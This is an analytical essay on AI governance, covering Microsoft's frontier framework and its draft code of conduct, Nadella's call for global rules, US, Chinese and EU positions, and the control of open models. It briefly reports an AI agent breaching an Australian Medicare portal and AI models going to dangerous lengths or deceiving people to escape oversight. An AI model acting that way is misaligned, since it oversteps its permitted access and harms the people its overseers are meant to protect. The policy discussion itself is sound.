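Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) stems from voluntary commitments that the company and 15 other AI laboratories made in May 2024. Microsoft published the first version in February 2025 and revised it a year later, after the EU completed its code of practice and California and New York passed their AI laws. The framework already tracked dangerous capabilities in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and the revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation.

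Microsoft runs general benchmarks on its most advanced models during and after the first stage of training, after fine-tuning, before deployment and then at least every six months. If a model shows signs of a tracked capability, testers assess it more deeply, trying to bring out everything it can do, and rate it low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, a model rates low if it can do software tasks that take a person less than an hour, and medium if it can do tasks that take a few hours. It rates high if it can do several days' worth of general work and recover from complicated errors, and critical if it can automate AI research at a fraction of the human cost.

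A high or critical rating requires further safeguards before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough. These thresholds make autonomy measurable, which Suleyman's list did not. But the framework has no thresholds for loss of control, because Microsoft is still working out how to test for it. Nadella wanted regulation of this danger in place before anyone used a lot of computing power. Microsoft's own executives make the final decision on release, and its experts decide when to involve outsiders.

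Microsoft also has rules for how AI is used. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal standard with separate chapters for AI developers and deployers. The company also has a code of conduct for business customers, written with the EU's AI Act in mind. If the shopkeeper's agent ran on a Microsoft service, that contract would partly make up for the lack of a regulator. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announces an alliance with 18 universities for red-team testing.

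Suleyman has meanwhile applied his 2024 list to his own division. In November 2025, after a limit on how much computing power Microsoft could use to train its own models ended, he formed a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the goal as systems that tend to be specific to one domain and are not highly autonomous.

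Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft on 14 September 2026, sets out how the company's in-house models should behave. It runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists its red lines, which neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, produce malicious deepfakes, or deceive people to escape oversight. They must stay within the task they were given, show their reasoning and accept shutdown. Any other AI they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. According to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026), a model that breaks the code is considered to have failed, a rule meant to stop models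 from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

The ban on cyberattacks addresses the weakness in Anthropic's tests, because a model that never attacks anything doesn't need to work out whether its target is real. But security teams also write attack code to check their own systems, and according to Gibson, the draft doesn't allow any.

*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the code in training and planned to publish a revised version toward the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027. The code also does not cover the OpenAI models that Microsoft has built many of its products on.

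On the day the draft came out, Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories should tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. Howard's certifiers could use that information. But Suleyman said the industry had discussed outside evaluators for years and still had to find a neutral one, define its job, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

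## Whether countries would agree on common rules

Nadella told Schwab that the world needed common rules for AI and that governments were already converging on them. Later events support the first claim much better than the second. "Common rules" can also mean several things, some of which are not binding.

| Instrument | What it is | If an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers |
|---|---|---|
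| Norm | An expectation that no court enforces | The industry thinks badly of a developer that doesn't warn the hospital |
| Technical standard | An agreed way of doing or measuring something | Developers all describe break-ins in the same format |
| National law | A binding rule within one country | The developer's government fines it for reporting late |
| Treaty | An agreement that binds the governments that join it | The developer's government has to alert the hospital's government |
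| International agency | A permanent body that governments set up and pay for | Its staff collect the reports and may inspect the developer |

### What Nadella and Varadkar wanted

Schwab expected global regulation to be very difficult because Europe and the United States already had different approaches, though China's premier had endorsed a global approach that morning. He asked Nadella whether something like the UN climate conferences or the International Energy Agency was desirable and realistic. The conferences are yearly meetings of the countries that joined a climate treaty. The agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, collects data and coordinates emergency oil stocks, but like the conferences, it does not regulate companies.

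Nadella called common global rules "very desirable", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Without global norms and standards, he said, it would be tough to contain AI, enforce rules or even advance the necessary research. He saw "broad consensus" emerging on testing models before launch and regulating applications by risk. But he did not know "whether there's a new agency" coming, and he didn't ask for one.

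Two days later, when a reporter asked Varadkar how to control AI's risks, he proposed an international treaty and an agency, and gave nuclear technology as a precedent. One weakness of the comparison is that nuclear inspectors can count and seal uranium, whereas an AI model is a file that people can copy. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and the United States already tries to control who gets them. In November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An international agency could in principle use control over chips to enforce shared rules, but Washington uses it to stay ahead of China.

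Varadkar knew that treaties are hard to conclude. In the meantime he was counting on the American executive order and on the "Brussels effect", in which the European Union regulates first and other countries copy it.

### Whether AI needs global rules

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, disagrees with Nadella about the need for common rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI policy has to be local because it should serve particular people's needs. He also thought that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

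This is a good argument about AI in hospitals and schools, where countries can reasonably want different things and mostly bear the consequences themselves. It doesn't work for the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal. Australia could prosecute or complain afterwards, but it had no say in how an American company supervised its agents. Nadella was right that such dangers need common rules, but his argument for them doesn't extend to every use of AI, and he did not say which uses it covers.

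### What happened to the evidence for convergence

Nadella said that "everybody's converging", citing an American executive order and a safety summit in Britain. He added that the European Union cared deeply and that China cared "a bit". The order, the summit and the political deal on the EU's AI Act had all come within six weeks in late 2023, so he was extrapolating from a very short period.

Others at Davos saw less agreement. Howard said that the rules in the EU, the United States and Japan were "all slightly different", and that even American states were taking their own approaches, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript of the town hall. Kuleba predicted that the world would split into two camps over AI, with Russia in the one that did not accept regulation. He was right to expect a split, but the United States has been the most open in refusing global rules.

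President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

The summits continued, but their subject changed. Britain's summit in November 2023 was about safety. At the next full summit after South Korea's in 2024, the Paris "AI Action Summit" of February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, as Hallam (2025) reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Britain's government, by contrast,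 agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China joined more than 80 other countries in endorsing a declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that it contained only voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capacity, and no concrete commitments. The lack of concrete commitments probably explains much of the difference from Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

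Such cooperation does exist. The American safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes a network of its counterparts abroad. The G7 countries have a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects companies' reports on how they apply it. These are norms and standards of the kind Nadella asked for, but they don't solve the enforcement problem he gave as a reason for wanting them.

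In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make binding rules. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence but don't prescribe policy. The dialogue's first meeting was planned for July 2026. Kratsios complained that the dialogue had "a general atmosphere of fear".

### The American, Chinese and European positions in late 2026

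On 22 September 2026 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about new safety risks, and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. In a speech to the General Assembly later that day, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI and said he would not stifle the technology, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

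Four days later, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, later said that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he warned that their approaches "will not always converge", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

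On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News reports differ on the next sentence. In Bloomberg's version, which Business Standard published as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would limit his objection to international rules rather than include strict American laws. "Globalist" seems more likely, since Trump had used the word at the UN and was again speaking to foreign leaders. But he isn't keen on domestic rules either. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that he stressed self-regulation over government rules at a meeting with AI executives in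 September.

At the same summit, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China has had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023. The rules require the chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values", so Nadella's statement that everyone wanted guardrails covered quite different aims. The European Union endorsed the New Delhi declaration and has kept its AI Act.

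Bessent said after the summit that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him telling CNBC both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first, broader version would cover the drones that Kuleba described at Davos, but the second probably would not, because a strike on a single target is hardly a major operation.

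Nadella was closer to right about what the rules would contain than about who would make them. The United States and China are discussing pre-release tests, which he wanted for foundation models. Kratsios rejected global governance but said that regulation by sector and use was best for adoption, which is close to what Nadella wanted for applications. But similar ideas in several countries are not a common rule, because each government can still change its mind alone, as the American government did a year after Nadella spoke.

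### Whether the industry meant it

Companies were also calling for regulation, and Sorkin asked whether they meant it. Suleyman answered that the calls were sincere "but I think we are all a bit confused", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript of the panel. He didn't say what the industry was confused about and went on to explain how much AI would change. Confusion would explain why executives asked for regulation in general more often than they supported a particular law.

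Microsoft itself was sending mixed messages. Its chief economist, Michael Schwarz, had told another World Economic Forum meeting in May 2023 that AI "clearly" must be regulated but that lawmakers should wait for "real harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023). He argued that nobody could predict where the problems would be, and that a rule should do more good than it prevents. The Sociable's *Microsoft CEO contradicts his own chief economist* (2024) quotes him comparing AI rules to driver's licenses, which governments introduced only after dozens of people had died in car accidents. He thought that requiring licenses for the first two cars on the road would have been a big mistake.

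At Davos, Nadella said that the technology industry had learned to think about unintended consequences from the start "as opposed to waiting for the unintended consequences to show up". The Sociable calls this the exact opposite of Schwarz's advice. That overstates the difference a little, because Nadella was talking about how companies should develop products and Schwarz about when governments should legislate. But they did disagree about self-improving AI, which Nadella wanted to regulate in advance.

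Schwarz's advice to wait makes sense for harms that start small and that society can correct, as with early cars, but not for an engineered pandemic, where the first case could kill more people than all the car accidents that led to driver's licenses. AI agents did real damage in 2026, so by his own standard there is no longer a reason to wait on them.

Microsoft officially favored stricter rules than its economist did. Three weeks after Schwarz spoke, the company called for licenses for the most powerful models, and that October it backed global licensing. A large company can sincerely want licensing and still profit from it, because a license costs a start-up proportionally more. Microsoft's response to rules it doesn't choose is therefore better evidence of whether it wants regulation.

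That response has been mixed too. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the US Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. A single national law would be consistent with Nadella's call for common rules, but Congress had none ready to replace the state laws, so the ban would have left much of the field without rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Also in June, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, argued publicly that regulation can help AI advance. That summer Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

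Nadella and Suleyman were probably sincere in wanting some regulation, but the lobbying suggests that Microsoft wanted uniform rules at least as much as strict ones. Several other American AI leaders went further in 2026, according to Xinhua, and called for a coordinated slowdown because they feared that AI might improve itself and escape control.

### Whether anyone can govern AI

Schwab doubted that politicians understood AI well enough to regulate it. Nadella replied that "nothing can outstrip our ability to govern it". He said the biggest lesson of history was not to be so in awe of a technology that people think they can't control it. He added that AI was the easiest technology in 70 years of computing, because computers now understand people, who no longer have to learn to understand them.

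How easy AI is to use has little bearing on how easy it is to control. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question without knowing why it gave a particular answer, and a tool that people can use without training is also easier to misuse. History is also less encouraging than Nadella suggested. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the materials are scarce and hard to make, but they have had much less success with computer viruses, which are very easy to copy.

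Suleyman expected AI to spread like a virus. He told the panel that general-purpose technologies become cheaper and easier to use until everyone has them. He found "dual use", the usual term for technology with civilian and military applications, too narrow for AI and preferred "omni-use". As an example, he said that much of the software Ukraine used for targeting and surveillance was open source, which is also a good example for the other side of the argument.

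At the town hall he said that the more centralized a model is, the easier it is for regulators to supervise. In January 2024 he saw "absolutely no harm" from open source and wanted to encourage it. He worried about open models five to ten years later, between 2029 and 2034, which would be four generations ahead. By his rule of thumb, each generation uses ten times as much computation as the last, so those models would be trained with 10,000 times as much.

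Suleyman's account is more convincing than Nadella's because it explains why AI is hard to control. A government can inspect a company that runs its model on its own servers, and can order it to shut the model down. Once a developer has published a model, people can run copies anywhere, and governments can't recall them. Regulators can then only act before publication. If even one country doesn't require dangerous models to pass a test first, developers there can still publish theirs for anyone in the world to download. So for open models, Nadella's confidence that people can govern AI depends on an international agreement, which he wrongly thought was already emerging.
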